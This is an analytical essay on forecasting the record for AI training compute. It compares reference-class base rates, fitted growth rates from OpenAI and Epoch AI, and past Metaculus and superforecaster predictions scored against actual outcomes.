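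Recognising a new trend also takes time. When progress seemed to have sped up, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that has studied past technological trends, started a new trend only at the third data point, after two fast steps in a row, as a rule of thumb. New compute records have arrived about every nine months, so waiting for two of them takes about a year and a half, which is most of the period a two-year forecast covers.

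### Choosing between classes

Deciding which years belong together is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, its frequency differs between them, and the data alone don't show which one to use. Grok 4's long-standing record is one case. Two earlier records, set by Google's DistBelief language model in 2013 and by AlphaGo Zero, stood for at least 17 months. In the two years after the seventeenth month, the record grew more than 500-fold in DistBelief's case and less than twofold in AlphaGo Zero's. A forecaster who uses this class has a base rate of one in two for a large jump, with a 90 percent range of 14 to 86 percent. The class fits today's situation more closely than "all windows since 2012" does, but with only two cases it provides almost no information.

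Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe, including accounts based on personal degrees of belief. Philosophers had treated it as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. His solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of a jump, given that the window belongs to the years since 2017, is then a valid probability, and it does not conflict with a different figure for the years since 2012. Hájek conceded that this leaves open which condition a person should act on.

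*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem efficiently, though they cannot settle an individual case. An insurer with a million drivers can test whether grouping them by age or by car predicts claims better. Someone forecasting the compute record has only one record to study, which yields one new two-year result every two years.

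Davidson took a more practical approach, weighting several reference classes by how relevant each seemed. The estimates for the three starting years are 67, 50 and 71 percent, and putting half the weight on any one of them and a quarter on each of the others gives 60 to 65 percent. The weights are judgments, but the answer doesn't change much with them, and publishing them lets readers substitute their own.

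Another objection concerns the term "outside view" itself. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, wrote that people now apply it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut feelings about what sounds too strange, and even detailed models. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. Forecasting research had found that reference classes work, and he thought people were wrongly treating that finding as support for the other methods. He recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method instead. He also accepted a correction from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held that a true reference class needs a large sample of closely similar cases, and that anything looser is an analogy.

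One reviewer commented on *Taboo "Outside View"* that people misuse many good concepts, such as "truth" and "capitalism", and that it is better to ask what a speaker means. Another commenter found the broad distinction useful because some arguments rely on patterns and others on mechanisms. Kokotajlo answered that what mattered was whether the taboo helps conversations in practice, and that reports differed.

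The reviewers make a fair case for keeping the term "outside view", but Kokotajlo's point about borrowed reputation applies to compute. Although counting windows has the form of reference class forecasting, it is close to an analogy by Yudkowsky's standard, because there are seven separate windows and at least one change in how developers train models. Writing "the outside view gives 67 percent" makes the figure sound better supported than writing "five of the seven separate windows since 2012", even though both describe the same evidence.

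### A wider class: jumps in other technologies

If the compute record is too short, the forecaster can look for similar cases elsewhere. AI Impacts made the largest attempt to collect such cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020. Its researchers wanted to know how often a technology leaps far ahead of its trend, as a starting point for judging whether AI might.

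The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from colleagues, readers and a public bounty, and looked for measurable trends behind them. They found 38 trends in 21 areas, such as the height of buildings, the length of bridges and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. For each new data point, they calculated how many years of progress it represented at the previous rate, then subtracted the years that had passed. For example, if a measure had been growing by 2 units a year and a new invention raised it from 600 to 800 five years after the last data point, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, or a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large, and a researcher judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the discontinuity "robust".

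Twenty of the trends had discontinuities of at least ten years, 88 in total. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the ten events, which include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons, and the SS Great Eastern, an 1858 steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Across the trends, large robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent a year, and 32 percent of trends had at least one.

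The selection makes these rates too high for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that the researchers deliberately looked for discontinuous cases, and it treats the result as a loose upper bound. The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a separate list of technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. AI Impacts had examined eight of them and found large, robust discontinuities in three. That is a higher share than 32 percent, but AI Impacts replied that some of Sempere's categories were as broad as "robotics", and one jump somewhere in a broad field is weak evidence of how often a typical trend jumps.

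The results also depend on the trend a researcher expects. Royal Navy warship tonnage between 1637 and 1876 has eleven discontinuities when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date. Compute forecasters have the same difficulty choosing a trend, and AI Impacts' larger sample does not remove it.

A bigger obstacle to using the study for compute is that it measures jumps in years of progress, and its base rate is for jumps of ten years. Nothing in the compute record comes near that. In the four years before AlphaGo Zero, the record grew about 9x a year. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's 24x step represented 17 months of progress, and it came 13 months after the previous record, so it was four months early. GPT-4 was about two and a half years ahead of the slow trend since AlphaGo Zero. At the average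 growth of 4.6x a year since 2012, a ten-year jump would mean a run about four million times larger than the last. A forecaster therefore can't use the study's base rate as the chance of a tenfold rise in two years, which is roughly what the trend produces anyway.

The study is more useful as evidence about which kinds of trend tend to jump. Trends in the size of objects had more than five discontinuities each, compared with an average of about two. Record training compute also measures size, and a company can raise it by deciding to spend more, as Isambard Kingdom Brunel did with the Great Eastern. The two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition accuracy, had no discontinuity of ten years or more, but they measure performance, whereas training compute is an input. Grace left open whether AI trends resemble the others because two cases were too few to tell.

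Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a large jump should expect more fast growth. But some jumps were followed by long stalls. It apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship that was larger than the Great Eastern by many measures, and nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for almost four thousand years. The compute record has one example of each pattern. It stalled after AlphaGo Zero, and after GPT-4 it grew 2.3x to 3.0x a year, compared with 1.8x a year between AlphaGo Zero and PaLM.

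## Fitted growth rates as base rates

Counting windows uses only the record at the start and end of each window, so it ignores every large run that fell just short of the record. The common alternative is to fit a line to the compute of many models and extend it forward. Most published growth rates for training compute come from fitted lines.

Training compute grows by multiplication, so forecasters fit the line to its logarithm. If C is a model's training compute and t is its release date in years, the line is

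log10(C) = a + b × t

The standard method, least squares, fits the line log10(compute) = a + b × year by choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. On this line, compute grows by a factor of 10^b a year and doubles every 0.301/b years. With b = 0.7, compute grows 5x a year and 25x in two years, doubling every 5.2 months.

Like a count of past jumps, a fitted growth rate is an outside view because it averages over past cases and does not use information about chips or budgets. But it gives a level of compute, such as 25 times today's, rather than a frequency, such as 4 windows in 8.

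### OpenAI's line and its critics

OpenAI popularized the method in 2018 by fitting a line to the training compute of about 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Compute along the line doubled every 3.4 months (many later writers quote 3.5), or grew 11.5x a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10x. OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of 2 or 3.

OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight chips, and from 2014 to 2016 large results used 10 to 100. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but added that one could not tell from past trends how long it would last.

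*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long anyone could afford to sustain OpenAI's growth rate. At that rate, the compute used in the largest experiment grew tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. A company willing to spend $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could sustain the trend for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain it for 5 to 6 years by spending $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, about the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Specialised chips that made computation 1,000 times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey gave the trend ten years at most.

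Carey's formula mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold rises per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold rise. With this corrected, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and reaches the limits a few months sooner.

Carey stressed that these dates were upper bounds, and the trend ended long before any of them. The record barely moved between 2018 and 2021, although the largest runs still cost millions of dollars and Carey's limit for a company was in the billions. A spending limit caps how long a growth rate can last, but it is no reason to expect the growth to last that long. Carey also reports that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US House committee he expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Growth of 10x a year from AlphaGo Zero would have produced a run of about 7 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2023. The record then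 was GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 3,000 times smaller.

Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* argued that OpenAI's trend line suggested very capable AI was further away than people had thought, whereas many readers took it as a sign that it was closer. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit had contributed less to progress than they realised, and the growth was harder to sustain. Garfinkel noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people nearly always read fast-rising research spending as bad news about future progress.

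A reply from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, accepted that the trend could not last but argued that Garfinkel was too pessimistic about capability. If people cannot measure AI systems' capability precisely, learning that the systems used more compute might mean that they are more capable than people had thought. Lacking newer data, the post also assumed that compute was still on OpenAI's trend line, although AlphaGo Zero's compute record had by then stood for 17 months.

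Lohn and Musser (2022), in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, repeated the cost argument with newer figures and concluded that OpenAI's growth rate could not continue for long. By then, record training compute had been far below OpenAI's trend line for years.

### One line or two

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems, about three times as many as earlier studies. The training compute of these systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, or 4x a year. The paper proposes that a separate group of very large models began with AlphaGo in late 2015, using about 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute in this group, which has only 16 models, doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months, or 2.3x a year.

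Separating ordinary models from very large ones helps to explain why OpenAI found such fast growth and Lyzhov almost none. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero climbs from the ordinary models to the very large ones, so it is too steep for either group. A line that starts at AlphaGo Zero begins at the top of the large group, so it rises little. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked out the large models by intuition and then found a statistical cut-off to match, and that the slower growth of the large models might be noise.

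### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 333 compute estimates, up from 98 two years earlier. Training compute for all notable models had grown 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90 percent interval 3.7x to 4.6x). The 2022 paper had defined the frontier by how far a model was above the average for its time. The 2024 study instead counted every model that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. Frontier compute grew 5.3x a year (4.9x to 5.7x) under the new definition, compared with 3.7x for the same data under the old one. Over two years, the new definition raises expected growth from 14x to 28x.

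The choice of a top-10 cut-off matters much less. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 and got growth rates between 5.15x and 5.44x. Those results don't cover the single largest run, which is the relevant one for a question about the record.

Epoch AI then tested a single straight line against three alternatives: a line whose slope changes once (a kink), a line that can also jump up or down at that point (a break), and a hyperbola, which steepens without limit. It compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so a lower score is better. A gap of more than 10 is usually considered very strong evidence. The table gives the scores for frontier models, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two Go systems that used the most compute. Scores are comparable only within a column.

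| Shape | BIC, all frontier models | Latest growth per year | BIC, without the two AlphaGo systems | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 239.3 | 5.3x | 222.4 | 5.3x |
| Kink | 201.4 | 3.3x | 201.5 | 4.2x |
| Break | 195.1 | 4.4x | 203.2 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbola | 276.1 | – | 261.6 | – |

The hyperbola fits worst, so there is no sign of ever-faster growth at the frontier. The kink and the break both fit much better than the straight line. Epoch AI resampled the data 1,000 times to check whether a few AI models were responsible for this result, and the straight line never fit best. The growth rate fell in about 2018, though the date could be any time from late 2016 to mid-2019.

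For notable models as a whole, no shape reliably beat the straight line. Epoch AI could not rule out a speed-up there.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn 2023) had already found the slowdown in Epoch AI's earlier data. Among models with at least a tenth of the previous record's compute, a kinked line fitted far better than a straight one. Lohn thought it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to rejoin the trend of the 2010s, and he suspected that diminishing returns were already discouraging developers. Epoch AI tentatively suggested that developers had at first used much less compute than they could have, so they could grow quickly until about 2018 by using what was already available, but that beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

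### Leaving out AlphaGo

Epoch AI's preferred summary, 4.2x a year since 2018, excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which it considered untypical because they learned by playing games and used most of their compute to simulate those games. With them included, the best kinked line rose only 3.3x a year after 2018 (2.8x to 4.1x), because the two systems raise the end of the early trend and so flatten the line after it. If the line can also jump at the break, the gap shrinks, with growth of 4.4x a year including them and 4.8x excluding them.

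Excluding AlphaGo Zero is reasonable for describing how fast training compute grows for ordinary models. It is a poor choice for forecasting jumps, because AlphaGo Zero was the largest single jump in the record, and dropping it as an outlier removes the kind of event being forecast. The reason for the exclusion has also weakened since 2024, because developers now spend much more compute on reinforcement learning for language models, and nobody proposes to exclude those models.

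Leaving out the two AlphaGo systems gives the same year-end records as using Epoch AI's low figure for AlphaGo Zero. The record then grows at least 10x in 6 of the 8 two-year windows since 2017, compared with 4 of 8 when AlphaGo Zero is counted at its full size. The exclusion therefore raises the base rate as well as the fitted growth rate.

The rates in the table all come from the same models and range from 3.3x to 5.3x a year. They imply growth of 11x to 28x in two years, so the expected growth is between 10x and 32x at every rate.

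### From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI checked its growth rate by testing how well it predicted the training compute of the largest models already known. GPT-4 fell between the values projected from GPT-3's compute at 4x and 5x a year. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, the same method gave 4 × 10^25 FLOP at 4x and 8 × 10^25 at 5x, compared with an estimated actual value of 5 × 10^25.

This is a weaker test than a forecast because Epoch AI used GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, among other models, to find the rate, and a line fitted to a set of points is unlikely to miss the last of them badly. The choice of starting point also helped, since the same 4x line started from AlphaGo Zero gives a record of 2.9 × 10^26 in March 2023, almost 14 times GPT-4's compute.

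Epoch AI asked how the method would have done with only the data from before GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2x a year for notable models from 2010 to mid-2020 and 6.9x a year for frontier models, so a forecaster could have justified any rate from about 3x to 7x. The table extrapolates from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP at each rate.

| Growth per year | March 2023 (GPT-4: 2.1 × 10^25) | December 2023 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 × 10^25) |
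|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.6 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 4x | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 5x | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| 7x | 7.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

Both models fall inside the range from 3x to 7x, and Epoch AI called this reasonably consistent. But by December 2023, the top of that range gives a compute forecast about 20 times higher than the bottom. A forecaster interested in the largest runs could reasonably have chosen the frontier rate of 6.9x, and she would have overestimated Gemini Ultra's compute by a factor of 5.6. That rate comes from Epoch AI's 2024 database, which she would not have had in 2020. If she had used OpenAI's trend, the best known at the time, her forecast would have been more than 30 times too high.

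A forecaster in 2022 could have made the opposite mistake and predicted too little growth. The most relevant rate in Sevilla and colleagues' February 2022 paper was 2.3x a year, for very large models. Extending the record at the time by that rate gives about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023, roughly a tenth of what Gemini Ultra used.

Epoch AI recommended the 4x to 5x annual range as a baseline for future growth, so the fairest test is how well it predicts training runs after the study. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra gives 4.5 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that month at an estimated 5 × 10^26, so the forecast was very good. By December 2026, however, the range rises to between 3.2 × 10^27 and 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and even the uncertain estimate for Claude Mythos 5 is 2.5 to 5 times lower. Undisclosed runs may account for some of the gap.

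### Four growth rates in 2026

Figures published or still in use in 2026 range from 1.35x to 5x a year.

| Source | What the rate describes | Growth per year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Top 5 language models since 2020 | 5x | 25x |
| Epoch AI | All notable models since 2010 | 4.4x | 19x |
| Sharma | Twelve chosen models, 2012 to 2026 | 3.5x | 12x |
| Clancy and Naugle | Median notable model, 2024 to 2025 | 1.35x | 1.8x |

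Epoch AI's rate of 5x per year is the most widely quoted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same rate for the most compute-intensive models and notes that, if it held until 2030, they could use about 3,000 times as much compute as now, which is 5x compounded over five years. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for its language-model rate is 4x to 6x, which over the same period gives a range of about 1,000 to 7,800 times.

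This rate also depends on starting in 2020. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the top 10 language models grew about 10x a year when it fitted a single line from 2017, but slowed to 5x a year after they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds in about 2020. Epoch AI's rate for notable models covers a longer period and many small models, so it is lower than the rate for top language models.

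Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, fitted a growth rate of 3.5x a year to the training compute of twelve models, from AlexNet to an estimated 2026 run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Sharma calls the rate fragile because removing one small model, Google's BERT-Large, raises it towards 4.2x. The 2026 estimate is also low, since Grok 4 had already used more compute in 2025. Growth from the first model to the last averages more than 4x a year, so the models in between pull the fitted rate down. By 2035, growth of 4.2x a year would make the largest run five times larger than growth of 3.5x would.

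Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compared the median training compute of the notable models that Epoch AI lists for each year, rather than fitting a line. The median rose 48x from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35x from 2024 to 2025. They attributed the 48x rise to the arrival of large language models and used the 1.35x rise in their comparison of growth rates. Their tables also give the mean and maximum, which follow a different pattern.

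| Notable models released in | Number | Median FLOP | Mean FLOP | Largest FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 48 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 37 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Growth, 2023 to 2024 | | 48x | 3.0x | 0.8x |
| Growth, 2024 to 2025 | | 1.35x | 6.5x | 13x |

In 2025, growth in median training compute almost stopped, while growth in the mean doubled its pace and the largest run grew 13x after shrinking the year before. The median follows the typical entry in the database, which in 2023 used about 1/800 as much compute as the largest, and it shifts whenever the mix of entries changes. The smallest model in the 2023 list used 5 × 10^16 FLOP, and the smallest in the 2024 list used about 10,000 times as much. The samples also shrink each year, partly because developers disclose less. A forecaster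 interested in record runs should therefore not use the median's 1.35x growth.

### The expected level and the scatter around it

A fitted growth rate gives the growth to expect over a forecast window, so compute is likely to pass a threshold well below that level and unlikely to pass one well above it. At 5x a year, expected growth over two years is 25x, so a doubling is close to certain and a 100x rise would be very surprising. For thresholds nearer 25x, such as 10x and 32x, the probability depends on how far single runs stray from the trend line, which the rate alone doesn't show.

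The interval around the growth rate, "4x to 6x", describes how precisely the data determine the slope of the trend line. Readers often mistake it for the spread of individual models around that line, but it would narrow as Epoch AI added more models, even if they were scattered as widely as before.

A line fitted to the year-end records from 2012 to 2026, the last of which is Claude Mythos 5, rises 4.2x a year. If the yearly deviations from the line were independent, the 90 percent interval for the slope would be 3.6x to 4.9x. The true interval is wider because the deviations aren't independent. The record was above the line at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and has been below it at six of the seven since. Individual records also fall far from the line, with a standard deviation of a factor of 4.4. The record was 28 times the line's value at the end of 2017 and one-seventh of it at the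 end of 2012.

Individual companies stray even further from fitted trends. Epoch AI fitted growth of 10.9x a year to the training compute of OpenAI's five flagship GPT models up to May 2024, with an interval from 4x to 63x, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the assumption of continuity as the main limitation of extrapolation, because it prevents the method from predicting a breakthrough or a plateau.

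The forecaster also has to decide where the extended line should start. Epoch AI's retrodiction applied the growth rate to the latest record. For the two years from the end of 2026, this method gives a rise of 4.2 × 4.2, or about 18x. The alternative is to read the level off the fitted line, which reaches about 4 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2028. That is 32 times the training compute of Claude Mythos 5. This rise is larger because the record is now below the line and would have to catch up. With a normal scatter of 4.4x around the line, the chance of at least a tenfold rise is about 80 percent. The calculation from yearly growth, which assumes that compute does not catch up after falling below the line, gave 68 percent.

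The record returned to the line after AlphaGo Zero, following about three years of slow growth. That is weak evidence that gaps close, because a line fitted to the whole period will have some records above it and some below. If Grok 4 still holds the record, the gap is larger, and a forecast read off the line would imply a 64x rise in two years. The last two-year window in which the record grew that much, measured from year-end to year-end, ended in 2017.

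## Forecasts of training compute, scored against outcomes

Three forecasting exercises in 2021 and 2022 covered the record for training compute or its cost, and most of their early target dates have now passed. Forecasters expected slightly too much growth in 2021 but far too little in late 2022, when their medians for 2025 were between one-eighth and one-seventeenth of the actual record.

### The 2021 tournament

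Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a prize tournament of 111 questions on AI progress. In one group of questions, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), forecasters predicted how much compute the largest training run would have used by each of several dates.

Each forecaster enters a probability distribution, and the combined forecast gives more weight to those with better track records. Prieto scored this combined forecast as it stood when each question closed, about one year before the January 2022 date and 22 months before the February 2023 date. The table gives the two training-compute results in petaflop/s-days.

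| Record by | Forecasters | Middle half of the forecast | Median | Outcome | Median too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 42 | 8,400 to 31,600 | 16,200 | 13,500 | 1.2x |
| February 2023 | 31 | 26,900 to 116,700 | 57,300 | 31,700 | 1.8x |

The median forecasts were 1.4 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the outcomes were 1.2 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Both outcomes were below the median but between the 25th and 75th percentiles. These were good forecasts. Counting from GPT-3, which held the training compute record when the questions closed, both medians imply growth of about 4.5x a year. The record grew 3.7x in the year to January 2022 and 3.3x a year between April 2021 and February 2023.

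The February 2023 result depended heavily on the date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not announce it until March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the training used about 243,000 petaflop/s-days. If the question had covered March, the same median would have been 4.2 times too low, and the outcome would have been well above the middle half of the forecast.

Metaculus has shown 13,500 as the result for the January 2022 forecast, in line with Prieto's data. Another version of the same question shows 321,000 beside the same forecast. That is 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4 used, so it cannot be the record for January 2022. It probably belongs to a later date in the group, and nobody can score it without the forecast for that date.

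Prieto concluded that the tournament's forecasters had overestimated progress in compute and underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The compute result is weak evidence about forecasts of training runs, because only two of the ten resolved compute questions concerned them. The others covered the world's fastest supercomputers and the price of graphics chips. Forecasters were too high on eight of the ten questions. Their worst miss was on graphics performance per dollar in January 2022, where the median forecast was three times the outcome. Prieto blamed that miss on temporary price spikes caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, and he thought the spikes made the evidence of bias much weaker.

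Prieto also gave each forecast a log score. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and each doubling of the probability density at the true answer adds one point. Both training-compute forecasts scored 0.87, which means their density at the true answer was 1.8 times that of an even spread. The tournament's average was 0.70, and the average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus called the comparison a bit unfair because many tournament questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site. Within the tournament, however, Prieto found that scores did not fall as the horizon lengthened.

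### Forecasts from late 2022

In 2022 Metaculus received a grant to forecast 30 measures of human progress from Our World in Data, including the compute used in the largest AI training run, at horizons of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years. Metaculus opened the public question, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022), on 12 October. It also hired about 20 professionals from the top 2 percent of its forecasters, and at least ten of them answered each question in their set. It published the results on 1 February 2023 in *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023).

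Forecasters expected training compute to double about every 10 months, or grow 2.3x a year, for at least the next few years. The medians below come from a forum summary that an AI model compiled, so they need some caution. They do fit the written forecast, with the professionals' medians doubling every 11 months between 2023 and 2025 and the public's every 10.

| Record for | Professionals | Public | Outcome | Medians too low by |
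|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 7.7x and 3.8x |
| 2025 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 17x and 7.6x |

The professionals were further off than the public at both dates. They had seen models grow a great deal between 2020 and 2022 and expected the next big model to be much larger too. They thought someone would probably soon release a model larger than Minerva, a Google model for mathematics that had used slightly more compute than PaLM. They expected GPT-4 by the end of 2023, but OpenAI had not disclosed its compute. For later years they mentioned diminishing returns, a shortage of training data and physical limits. Some expected growth to slow to the rate at which chips get cheaper, possibly as early as 2025. One professional put that rate at 1.35x a year.

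A 10-month doubling time is almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues had published for very large models in February 2022, using data that included the long pause after AlphaGo Zero. Metaculus does not name its source for the figure, but a careful forecaster would probably have used the published rate.

But the growth rate caused only about 30 percent of the professionals' error for 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the unseen GPT-4 run. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with nearly eight times Minerva's compute by the time the public question opened. Starting from GPT-4 at the end of 2022, growth of 2.3x a year gives 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, half of Grok 4's compute.

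The Metaculus user's 2019 forecast for July 2020 missed in the opposite direction, also mainly because of its starting point, the inflated AlphaStar estimate. The largest misses in both directions therefore came mostly from not knowing how large the record was at the time.

### The $35 million median

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022, and forecasting stopped on 31 October. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts. They worked in teams and had to write reasons that might persuade others. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

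Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the superforecasters' median forecast of 2024 spending was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. The experts started with much higher figures and lowered them during the discussions. The 90 percent ranges imply annual spending growth until 2050 of 6 to 11 percent for the superforecasters and 6 to 20 percent for the experts. Epoch AI's range, based on historical trends, was 34 to 91 percent.

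The teams wrote down their arguments, which show how they used the recent record:

- Training costs seemed to have been "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years, since AlphaZero and PaLM had cost about the same.
- Spending was far below OpenAI's old trend. GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, a small fraction of Lyzhov's estimate for a run on the trend.
- One team cited the estimate from AI Impacts that the trend could last only until about 2023 or 2024, when a single experiment would cost $200 billion.
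- Meta and Google were cutting costs, and the days of "easy money" might be over.
- Research at DeepMind had suggested that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would run short of text, so GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla model.
- Cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size.

The AI Impacts estimate is a poor reason for a low forecast, because if the trend becomes unaffordable only at $200 billion, costs could still grow far beyond $35 million. The stronger argument was that costs had been flat, which was a fair description of what outsiders could see.

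Some participants argued for higher figures because rich companies were competing, AI products were starting to earn money, and governments might fund something like the Manhattan Project. One of the teams that recorded such arguments still had a median forecast of $25 million for 2024.

No official result for the spending question seems to be public. Epoch AI estimated that the largest reasonable training run in 2023 cost $60 million, so some company had probably already spent more than the superforecasters predicted for 2024. Metaculus' question *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following* resolved at $178 million for its earliest year, five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts'. Metaculus forecasters' median for that year was $128 million, with a middle half of $60 million to $214 million, so their median was too low by a factor of 1.4.

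Forecasts of training cost are harder to score than forecasts of compute, because the cost of a run depends on whether the analyst counts chip rental, a share of the chips' purchase price, or the price of the whole cluster. Epoch AI and Metaculus may not use the same method.

Other people had guessed higher than the superforecasters' $35 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares that figure with the $1 billion that Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, had assumed for 2025. Her figure was probably too high, though Metaculus forecasters later gave medians of $379 million and $873 million for the next two years in their question. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen point out that one of them had predicted $100 million training runs in a scenario written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. This was one person's scenario,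 and the three chose which successes to mention, but it was closer than the median of 80 superforecasters.

### Did the errors change sign?

Forecasters who take their base rate from the most recent years are likely to overestimate growth after a fast period and underestimate it after a slow one. The record for training compute grew quickly until 2018 and then slowly until 2022, so this method should have produced forecasts that were too high around 2019 and too low from about 2021.

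A simple rule shows what the habit would have produced. It extends the record at the time of each forecast, assuming the average yearly growth of the previous three calendar years continues. A second rule uses average growth since 2012. Both rules use today's estimates, including OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, so they rely on better data than the forecasters had. The 2019 row is the Metaculus user's forecast, and the last two rows are the professionals' medians. All figures are in FLOP.

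| Forecast made | Record by | Forecast | Previous three years' growth | Average growth since 2012 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | July 2020 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| January 2021 | January 2022 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| April 2021 | February 2023 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Late 2022 | End of 2023 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
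| Late 2022 | End of 2025 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The forecasts did change from too high to too low, but later than the habit of extrapolating recent growth would predict. In early 2021 the training compute record had not quite doubled in three years, so a forecaster who extrapolated from those years would have been three to six times too low. The Metaculus forecasters of 2021 were slightly too high because they expected growth of about 4.5x a year. They may have looked at the whole period since 2012, or only at language models, whose compute was below the record but had been growing very fast. With Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, growth over the previous three years was 3.6x a year, and extrapolating it gives forecasts of 1.1 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24, both close to the outcomes.

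The late-2022 medians look like extrapolations from recent years. The professionals' figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the three-year rule at both dates. The superforecasters' remark that costs had been "stuck" reflects the same reasoning.

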